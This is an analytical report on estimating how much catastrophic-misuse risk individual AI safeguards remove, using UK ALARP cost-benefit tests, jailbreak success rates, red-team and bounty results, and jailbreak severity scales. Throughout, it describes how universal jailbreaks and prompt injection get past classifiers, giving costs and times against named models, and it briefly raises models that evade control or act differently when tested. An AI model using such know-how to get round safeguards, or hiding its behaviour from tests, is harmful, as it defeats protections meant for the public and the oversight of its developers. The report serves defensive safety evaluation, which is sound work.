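# Estimating how much catastrophic risk an individual AI safeguard removes

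## What it means for one safeguard to remove risk

Companies that develop large AI models add safeguards, which are measures that reduce the harm a model could lead to. Some of that harm could be catastrophic. A model that knows enough biology to help a vaccine researcher might also help someone start an epidemic, and a model that finds software flaws for the owner of a power grid might also find them for an intruder. But safeguards take engineers' time and computing power, can slow the model down, and turn away some people with harmless requests. Developers repeatedly have to decide whether another safeguard is worth these drawbacks, which requires some estimate of how much risk it would remove.

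Developers mostly rely on four kinds of safeguard. Refusal training further trains the model to decline requests for dangerous help. Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check what the user types or what the main model is about to send back, and block what looks harmful. Access restrictions limit who may use a model or its riskier abilities, for instance to customers whose identity or profession the developer has checked. Monitoring means searching usage records for signs of abuse, so the developer can close accounts, fix weaknesses or alert the police.

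### The legal test

Older industries have long had to decide when a safety measure is worth taking, and British law sets an unusually demanding test. A company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The phrase gets its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the quantity of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner can avoid the duty only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

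The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, deliberately biases decisions towards safety, and thinks the bias should grow with the risk. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure goes ahead if its benefits exceed its costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, says a company must adopt a measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. So a company may have to spend a good deal more on a measure than the measure is worth in money.

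HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the test into arithmetic. A company may refuse a measure only if

cost > disproportion factor × value of the risk reduction,

and for a measure that prevents deaths, the value of the risk reduction is

fall in the yearly chance of the event × deaths if it happens × money value of one death avoided.

The disproportion factor is how many times larger than the benefit a safeguard's cost may be before the disproportion counts as gross. No court has set its value, and HSE says it has no algorithm for doing so. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb put forward at a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The checklist applies a factor of 10 to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and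 the plant will run for 25 years. Removing the risk altogether is valued at £9,283, so the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. The sum is small relative to the harm because an explosion is so unlikely.

Most employers never do a full comparison of a safeguard's costs and benefits. They follow good practice that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has already accepted, and a cost-benefit analysis cannot excuse them from it. HSE keeps the full comparison for complex cases and for new technologies that have no established good practice, and safeguards on AI models reasonably fit the latter description. A developer cannot settle the matter by copying its competitors, because HSE warns its staff that a practice can be universal in an industry and still fall short. HSE also warns them that a high standard does not become compulsory because a few firms have adopted it.

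### A worked example

Suppose an attack that would kill 100,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a new safeguard would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000. Expected deaths would fall from 100 a year to 50. At an illustrative £2 million per death, avoiding 50 deaths is worth £100 million a year. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer could refuse the safeguard only if it cost more than £1 billion a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a similar official figure of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the human loss and the rest represents financial costs such as lost production.

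Now keep everything the same except the effect of the safeguard.

| Cut in the yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths avoided per year | Value at £2 million per death | Highest cost the developer must accept, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000) | 50 | £100 million | £1 billion |
| By 10% | 10 | £20 million | £200 million |
| By 1% | 1 | £2 million | £20 million |

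A safeguard that costs £50 million a year is a bargain on the top line, but on the bottom line it costs 25 times what it is worth, and the developer can apparently refuse it. The result depends mainly on the estimate of risk removed, which differs by a factor of fifty between the two lines. HSE's figures matter less. Its rules of thumb for the public span a factor of five, and its value for preventing a death has not quite doubled since 2003, before adjusting for inflation. The starting chance of 1 in 1,000 is also a guess.

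Even the refusal on the bottom line is shaky. The cost exceeds the permitted limit by a factor of 2.5, but according to the checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. HSE does not find a refusal compelling when the margin is smaller than the uncertainty, unless the analyst has already used the most cautious value. If that rule were applied strictly to AI, where the uncertainty is far larger, developers could refuse very few safeguards by calculation. This errs on the side of safety, but it gives little help to a developer who must choose among a dozen candidate safeguards and has the staff to build three.

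Some of HSE's accounting rules also fit AI awkwardly. HSE counts only costs that fall on the company. If a classifier refuses a toxicologist's legitimate question, the toxicologist's lost time does not count, though the developer's lost subscription revenue might. When estimating benefits, the company must count every risk that the measure reduces, so a developer would include any chemical attacks prevented by a classifier built to stop help with biological weapons.

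The money value per death also needs care. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, explains that the standard figure values a small change in the risk of dying, not a life. In the example, the risk to any one person is small. If all the victims were among the UK's roughly 69 million residents, each resident would face about a 1.5 in a million chance of death a year. But the deaths would come all at once, and HSE holds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE wants the judgement of gross disproportion to reflect this but doesn't say by how much. *The Green Book 2026* also limits appraisals, with some exceptions, to effects on UK residents, although an epidemic would spread beyond the UK.

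A more basic objection is that decisions should not depend on such numbers at all. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, looked at how other industries use limits on estimated risk and asked whether AI companies should do the same. Many of those industries apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to risks that fall between two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the principle is vague and stifles innovation, but their main worry about AI is that risk estimates are "still highly unreliable". They advise companies to rely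 mainly on capability thresholds, which are tests of what a model can do that trigger extra safety measures, and to let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them.

The advice is sensible for deciding when to add safeguards, but less useful for deciding which ones to add or when to stop. A developer can use a capability threshold to judge when its model has become dangerous enough to need protection. To choose between a second classifier and a stricter identity check, the developer still has to estimate, at least roughly, what each would prevent.

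### Base risk, uplift and what is left to remove

How much risk a safeguard removes depends on what it is compared with, and it is easy to choose the wrong comparison. People attempted biological attacks and broke into electricity networks before chatbots existed, so some of the risk would exist without AI. The base risk is the expected harm per year from a given threat if the AI model were not available. Uplift is the extra expected harm, or the extra chance of success for an attacker, that the model adds. The marginal risk reduction of a safeguard is the risk with all the other safeguards in place minus the risk once this one is added. The UK Health and Safety Executive uses the same baseline for its ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. It tells inspectors to judge each option against the present situation, so a company gets no credit for what an existing measure already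 prevents.

These definitions limit what a safeguard can achieve. A safeguard on a model can remove the help that the model gives, but it usually can't remove the danger from people who would have managed without that help. In the earlier example, if nine tenths of the 1 in 1,000 chance is base risk, a perfect safeguard, one that blocked every harmful request and nothing else, would avoid 10 expected deaths a year, not 50. Claiming that a safeguard halves the risk therefore implies that the model at least doubled it. Two people can agree completely about how well a classifier performs in tests and still disagree fivefold about its value, because one of them thinks the model adds much less to the danger.

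Monitoring is a partial exception. If a developer notices someone planning an attack and tells the police, this may stop a person who would have attacked even without the model, and so remove some of the base risk as well.

### Why the number is hard to get

These definitions are hard to turn into a usable figure because the base risk is unobserved, attackers adapt, blocked attackers have alternatives, and safeguards work jointly.

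Attacks that kill 100,000 people are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting past cases. Major industrial accidents pose the same problem. Analysts must estimate both how often they happen and how bad they are, and HSE observes that uncertainty is generally greatest for the unlikely events with the worst consequences. An engineer at a chemical plant can build up an estimate from the failure rates of valves and alarms, but no such rates exist for people who might attempt a mass killing, so analysts ask experts instead. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies mostly asked whether a model might cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was.

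AI safeguards also differ from valves and alarms because people look for ways around them. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy it. A classifier that stopped nearly every test attack in the month of release may stop far fewer a year later, even if its code hasn't changed. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related criticism of work on AI safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to try to show that a system is acceptably safe. They think this work relies too heavily on tests at the moment of deployment, whereas older safety-critical industries keep the argument under review from design to decommissioning. An estimate of how much risk a safeguard removes likewise applies to a particular time and needs revising as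 attackers learn.

An attacker blocked by one model can turn to another developer's model, a search engine, or a knowledgeable friend. This displacement can cancel most of a safeguard's benefit without showing up in any test of the safeguard. HSE requires companies to account for a similar effect in factories. If a ventilation system protects workers by blowing fumes into the street, the company must subtract the added risk to the public from the benefit to the workers. An AI developer would similarly subtract the harm that blocked attackers go on to do with other tools. That harm is much harder to estimate, because the developer loses sight of attackers once it blocks them. It also depends partly on what other companies do, so the same safeguard may remove more risk when every leading model has a similar one.

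Safeguards also overlap. If two classifiers each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of those requests get past both. If the same trick fools both, which safety engineers call common-cause failure, up to 10% can get past, and at that limit the second classifier adds nothing. Even when the mistakes are unrelated, the value of each classifier depends on whether the other is already in place. Either one alone would stop 90% of dangerous requests, but whichever the developer installs second stops only a further 9%. Together they stop 99%, so their separate figures can't simply be added. Dividing the credit between them requires a separate method.

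Nearly all the worked estimates concern misuse, in which a person uses the model to do harm. Estimates for models that cause harm on their own, by evading the control of the people who run them, are much rarer. Koessler and colleagues still called that danger more speculative in 2024, but the scarcity also has practical causes. For misuse, analysts can look up how often people have attempted such harm in the past and what stopped them, and a developer can pay skilled outsiders to act as attackers and see how long the safeguards delay them. When a model acts on its own, the safeguards have to hold against the model itself, and there is no comparable history from which to take a base risk. If the model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test may be poor evidence of what it would do outside. Uplift also loses its ordinary meaning, because without the model there would be no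 attacker.

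## Measures of how hard a safeguard is to get past

Developers can measure how well a safeguard resists attempts to get past it more directly than they can measure any other part of the estimate. They and outside testers report this as a refusal rate, an attack success rate, the hours or dollars someone needs to find a reliable jailbreak, or a severity score for a known jailbreak. A safeguard can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of them measures how much the safeguard reduces risk.

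### Refusal rates

The simplest test sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests and measures the share it refuses. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so better tests also count refusals of harmless requests. Scale AI's *FORTRESS* (2025) has 500 expert-written requests designed to draw out dangerous help with weapons, terrorism or crime, each paired with a harmless version. AI graders answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about each response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a low average risk score of 14 out of 100, but it also refused harmless requests more often than any other model tested. The *FORTRESS* leaderboard lists both scores.

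Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced the Safety Index, which averages a model's refusal rate on harmful requests and its compliance rate on harmless ones, with extra weight on refusals. The index uses four public test sets, including a version of FORTRESS, and a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias.

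A single index number helps a customer choose a model, but it is less useful for deciding whether a safeguard's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The developer needs to see the two separately, and the index combines them using a fixed trade-off. Comparisons between models can also mislead, because Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those apply, but runs open-weight models (which anyone can download) on its own machines without classifiers. A gap between a commercial model and an open one may therefore come from training, filters or both.

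Lists of single requests also don't show what happens when a user persists. In a paper of 13 November 2026, reported by Business Standard, Anthropic gave the example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner, through questions that each look harmless alone. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so that the conversation can develop differently each time, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also warned that test questions can leak into training data, so a model may pass by recognising them.

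A model's refusal rate on plain requests is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the non-profit FAR.AI ran in the summer of 2026. FAR.AI sent leading models 360 requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, ten times each and without any jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave useful help with one of the 360. When FAR.AI then tried jailbreaks on the same models, it found 249 that worked reliably against Gemini and none against GPT-5.6 Sol. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, found that none of 39 models scored as well under attack as in normal use.

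### Testing with and without the safeguard

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Testers apply jailbreaks to a set of harmful requests, send them to the model and grade the answers. The result describes the whole system, including the model's training and any filters around it. To isolate the effect of one safeguard, testers must run the same attacks against versions of the system that differ only in that safeguard.

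Measuring how much protection a classifier adds requires testing three versions of the model. The first has its refusals and filters removed, so it gives attackers the most help. The second has refusal training, and the third has both refusal training and the classifier. The drop in successful attacks from the first version to the second is the effect of the training, and the further drop from the second to the third is the effect of the classifier. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies must publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. Without the earlier results, a reader can't tell a well-guarded model from one that has little dangerous knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* offers a way to compare safety-trained models with versions trained only to be helpful.

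*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two classifiers, one that reads what the user types and one that reads what the model writes. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to permit and what to block, then tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on a Claude model. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, adding the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The model already had refusal training when the 86% was measured, so the classifiers themselves stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

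A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that it deliberately blocks, and made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Two classifiers are comparable only when they refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore set an older and a newer design to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations before comparing them.

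The comparison was still slightly confounded, because the older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They may be right, but a strict test with and without the safeguard would not need that assumption.

### Why a success rate is not a risk reduction

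It is tempting to read a fall from 86% to 4.4% as a 95% cut in risk. But that would be true only if each attacker tried once, and nothing obliges an attacker to stop there. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 4% chance per try, 50 tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%.

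| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 4% | 4% | 34% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |

If an attacker needs one success and can make 50 tries, a classifier that cuts the success rate per try from 86% to 4% lowers the attacker's overall chance of success by only about an eighth. Another tenfold cut, to 0.4%, would lower that chance much more, although it looks like a small improvement next to the first. The number of tries an attacker can make matters as much as the success rate per try, and it depends on things outside the classifier, such as whether the developer closes accounts that repeatedly trigger it.

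Some testers now report how many attempts an attacker gets. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs containing instructions it should not follow. Attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time, which would be about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives its prompt-injection results "within 15 attacks", which range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model. The tracker's results also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

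Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. If one of 25 methods always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 4%. An attacker who keeps repeating a useless method will never get through, while one who knows the working method will get through every time. Safety researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any request, and a safeguard can easily have one even when the average success rate is low. In the FAR.AI tests, 18 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks (under 2%) proved reliable against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an attacker needs only one of them.

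A success rate can also overstate the danger, because a successful jailbreak may produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard multiple-choice science exam. The model scored 74% normally, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model did only slightly better than chance under the second jailbreak. An attacker who can't tell good instructions from bad ones gains little from such answers.

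It would be unwise to count on this loss of quality, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable. Their own graders checked whether answers were detailed and on topic, but not whether they were correct. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it covered at least half as many of the expected points as the unsafeguarded model's answer. This excludes vague answers, but not answers that are detailed and wrong.

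### Hours to a reliable jailbreak

If attackers can keep trying, it makes sense to measure the effort they need to get past a safeguard, called the evasion cost. Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five of the eight.

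| Design | Queries sent | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | about 19 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | about 9 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap version of the joint classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | about 9 | none |

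These figures are closer to what a risk estimate needs, since they describe the effort an attacker must make, but they rest on very few events. If the first two designs were equally hard to beat, the joint classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 flaws about a quarter of the time by chance. The red-teamers also reported their own hours. The "none" in the bottom row depends on who was looking, because expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

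The final system added a third kind of check, which reads signals inside the model as it works. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for it. By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If discoveries come at a steady pace, 1,700 hours without one are compatible with one universal jailbreak every 570 hours or so, which is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person.

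The same system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers. A developer can choose between the two without estimating the risk of a biological attack, because the new one is harder to get past and flags less ordinary traffic. The developer would need that estimate to decide whether to pay for a classifier at all.

Measurements in hours also go out of date. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months on some models, though testers still broke every system they tried. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation, and Davies attributed the gains to engineering investment. Only the person who finds a jailbreak needs the 7 hours, because others can copy it once it is published.

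### Dollars, and the FAR.AI leaderboard

The time it takes to get past a safeguard is hard to compare between models when different people attack each one. FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 avoids this by running the same automated attacks against every model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

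Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the team filtered the attacks in stages. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in one domain, such as chemistry, then on at least half of 24. The team ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of finding the first one, by domain |
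|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biology over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biology over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 in every domain |

The headline that two models broke for under $300 uses the average cost, which is the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so the team also estimated the expected cost of reaching the first:

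cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds.

The formula assumes an attacker who tests each candidate attack 8 times, drops it if fewer than half of the trials work, and then runs about 100 trials on each remaining one to confirm that it is reliable. It also corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do.

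The ranking of the models stayed the same under every change the team made to these assumptions, but the dollar figures changed. For an attacker who skips the cheap trials, the typical cost for Gemini rises from $393 to about $3,300. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. They support a claim that one model is much easier to break than another, but the $58 figure was not designed for use in a model of attackers' budgets.

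The $14,200 figure needs even more care. It comes from the same rule of three and is identical wherever the search found nothing, which suggests that it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the safeguard. A search ten times larger that also failed would have raised the figure about tenfold. The figure also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. The team left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, although these can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reported that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the search, to help with cyberattacks.

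The biology results are weaker evidence than they look. The team checked its automated graders against human judgement on 600 responses and found that the graders rarely raised false alarms but missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% mark. The team did find ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3, so attacks could still reach the mark, but the graders' misses could partly explain the "none found" result in biology.

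Outsiders can't switch off a commercial model's filters, so the leaderboard can't compare a model with and without them, but its results hint that filters help. Timm and colleagues sent plain requests without jailbreaks and recorded how often each company's system rejected them before the model wrote anything. For biology, all four systems rejected at least 80% of requests this way, and random search found no universal jailbreak on any of them. For cyberattacks, Gemini and Grok rejected none, and the search found universal jailbreaks on both. However, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected almost no chemistry requests at this stage and the search still found no universal jailbreak, perhaps because of better training or filters that act later. Anthropic's November paper separates observational tests, which describe how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular change altered the behaviour.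 The leaderboard evidence is observational, so it can't settle how much of the protection comes from the filters.

### Severity scores

Success rates and search costs count all jailbreaks of a given kind equally, though some unlock far more than others. Two scales published in 2026 grade individual jailbreaks, but only for cyberattacks. Anthropic proposed one in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released the other in November. Tom's Hardware notes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the two are similar, but it could not confirm whether Anthropic contributed to the Forum's version.

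| | Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain; breadth of that gain | Capability gain; capability scope |
| How easily the jailbreak spreads | Ease of weaponization; discoverability | Ease of deployment; ease of discovery |
| How the scores combine | Added up to give one of five levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (critical) | Four scores of 0 to 3, added up to a rating from low to critical |
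| Special role of capability gain | A score of zero ends the grading at level 0 | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest |

On both scales, capability gain means how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

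This rule brings the scales closer to measuring uplift than any success rate can, because it accounts for what the attacker could have done anyway. But the grades still don't measure the amount of risk. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below but does not say how many times, and neither scale estimates how many people would use the jailbreak or what they would do with it. The draft adds its four scores together, so a jailbreak that gives only a modest gain in capability can still get a higher total if it is easy to find. Reviewers may raise Anthropic's final level above the calculated one but never lower it. This is sensible for deciding which flaw to fix first, but it would bias an estimate of expected harm upwards. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

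The moving baseline also leaves out the benefit of fixing several companies' models at once. If two equally capable models will both help with the same attack after a jailbreak, each company can point to the other's model and rate its own jailbreak as adding little. Each rating is correct on its own, because an attacker blocked from one model could switch to the other. But fixing both models would remove the help altogether.

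## Red teamers and bounty hunters as stand-ins for real attackers

Developers can't watch terrorists or criminal gangs try to get past a safeguard, so they have other people attack it. They hire red-teamers, pay bounties to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and let government testers attack a model before release. If these people fail, or need many hours to succeed, developers infer that real attackers would also fail or need at least as long.

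Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch how a developer could argue that misuse of a guarded model poses little risk in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The argument uses testers' results as evidence about real attackers, and it assumes that the testers are, on average, better at evading safeguards than the people they stand in for, have at least the same resources and information, and gain from succeeding.

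The comparison also has to specify the attacker. Clymer and colleagues choose someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) criticizes developers for often leaving such assumptions unstated and proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, money and time horizon. Bounty hunters tend to be good at jailbreaking but may know no biology, so their failure is weak evidence that a government laboratory would fail too.

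### What the main exercises found

Anthropic published unusually detailed records of two exercises in early 2025. The first was a private bounty, which drew 800 applications. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get a Claude model guarded by prototype classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, open to anyone for a week.

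| | Private bounty | Public challenge, 3 to 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours |
| Money paid | $95,000, up to $15,000 per report | $55,000 to four winners |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one, plus one borderline case |

None of the 113 reports in the private bounty contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the unsafeguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, so the bounty tested a system that few customers would have tolerated.

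Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would already show a worrying gap. Anthropic's paper partly addresses this by pooling each tester's reports. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unsafeguarded model gives, the best tester got answers to six of the ten questions.

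One entry seemed at first to have succeeded completely. Anthropic traced it to an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) through after a classifier had flagged the answer, and did not count it against the classifiers. Excluding it is fair when comparing classifiers, but an estimate of risk should include it, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

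Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of the public challenge. Four entrants passed on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had closed the challenge on the fifth day, it would have reported that nobody succeeded, as in the private bounty. Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so it is hard to tell whether the extra time or the extra money led to the later successes.

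Anthropic repeated the private exercise on its 2026 classifiers. No bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but Cunningham and colleagues report that after 30 hours one tester found a jailbreak that worked on most of the questions.

Government experts have done better. Davies reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, broke every system they tried. AISI estimates that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse requests took about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In 2026, The Decoder reported that AISI had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

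These times vary with the model and the kind of request. The UK government summarised the 40-fold rise as an improvement "between model generations", but AISI limits it to certain models and kinds of request. On one model, Davies reported about 5 hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of topics. A developer that quoted the biology figure for the whole model would overstate the time an attacker needs for other harmful requests by a factor of 30.

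### Where testers are stronger and where they are weaker

Testers are usually more skilled than the novices they stand in for. Anthropic's private group included university professors and experienced red-teamers as well as newcomers. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors for their record of evading safeguards and drop those who do much worse than the rest. But Anthropic chose people partly for "demonstrated ethical judgment", which is prudent when testers handle dangerous material but excludes the people most like offenders. Some attackers are also more skilled than the bounty hunters, since outside experts broke a 2026 design that the bounty hunters had failed to break.

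Testers also tend to have better information than real attackers. Anthropic described the system's architecture to its private testers and told them which of their answers had passed. In the public challenge, an automatic grader gave that feedback immediately. A real attacker could check a recipe only by following it, which takes much longer. Clymer and colleagues suggest a more realistic test, in which testers are not told what a correct answer contains and are penalized heavily for each wrong submission. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave AISI's testers deep non-public access, including to versions of its models without safeguards, when they tested its biological safeguards. Their times are short partly for that reason, and an outsider would probably need longer.

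After release, attackers can catch up by reading what others have published. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue while the model is in use, with testers free to search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets.

Testers can't legally open accounts with stolen identities or hire a criminal to do it. Clymer and colleagues propose that a separate team measure how long it takes to get round identity checks, and that experts then adjust the result for illegal methods. The final figure therefore depends partly on expert judgement. Test rules can also help the testers. During the public challenge, Anthropic did not change its classifiers or investigate people who kept triggering them, though it could do both in normal use.

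Attack tools also change. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours people spent in a 2025 bounty may be a poor estimate of the hours an attacker would need with such software.

Most bounty hunters spend little time compared with a determined attacker. By Anthropic's totals, participants averaged about 26 hours each in the private bounty and 11 in the public challenge. One of the universal jailbreaks in the 2026 tests took 100 hours to find. An exercise where most people stop after a day or two of work can miss jailbreaks of that kind. Someone who has spent months preparing an attack might well persist long enough to find one, though an impulsive offender might give up after an evening.

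Paying testers only partly reproduces the motives of real attackers. Testers earned their reward once an answer reached half the detail of the unsafeguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading rules instead of the safeguards. Real attackers gain nothing from a high score, so some of the 4,720 hours went into attacks they wouldn't bother with, and the total overstates the effort spent trying to defeat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also warn against using testers who own shares in the developer, since they would profit from a release and might not try their hardest.

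### From a few hundred testers to everyone else

Even if testers matched real attackers in every respect, their failure to find a universal jailbreak would still leave a good deal of risk, because a popular model has far more users than any exercise has testers. By the rule of three, if 300 testers all fail, a developer can say with 95% confidence that each person's chance of finding a universal jailbreak is at most about 3/300, or 1%. If the chance were 1%, about 100 of 10,000 equally motivated users would find one.

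The 1% is an upper limit, and the true chance may be far lower. But 300 testers can hardly distinguish the possibilities that matter.

| True chance per person | Chance that 300 testers all fail | Expected finders among 10,000 users | Chance of at least one finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 10 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | 0.1 | 10% |

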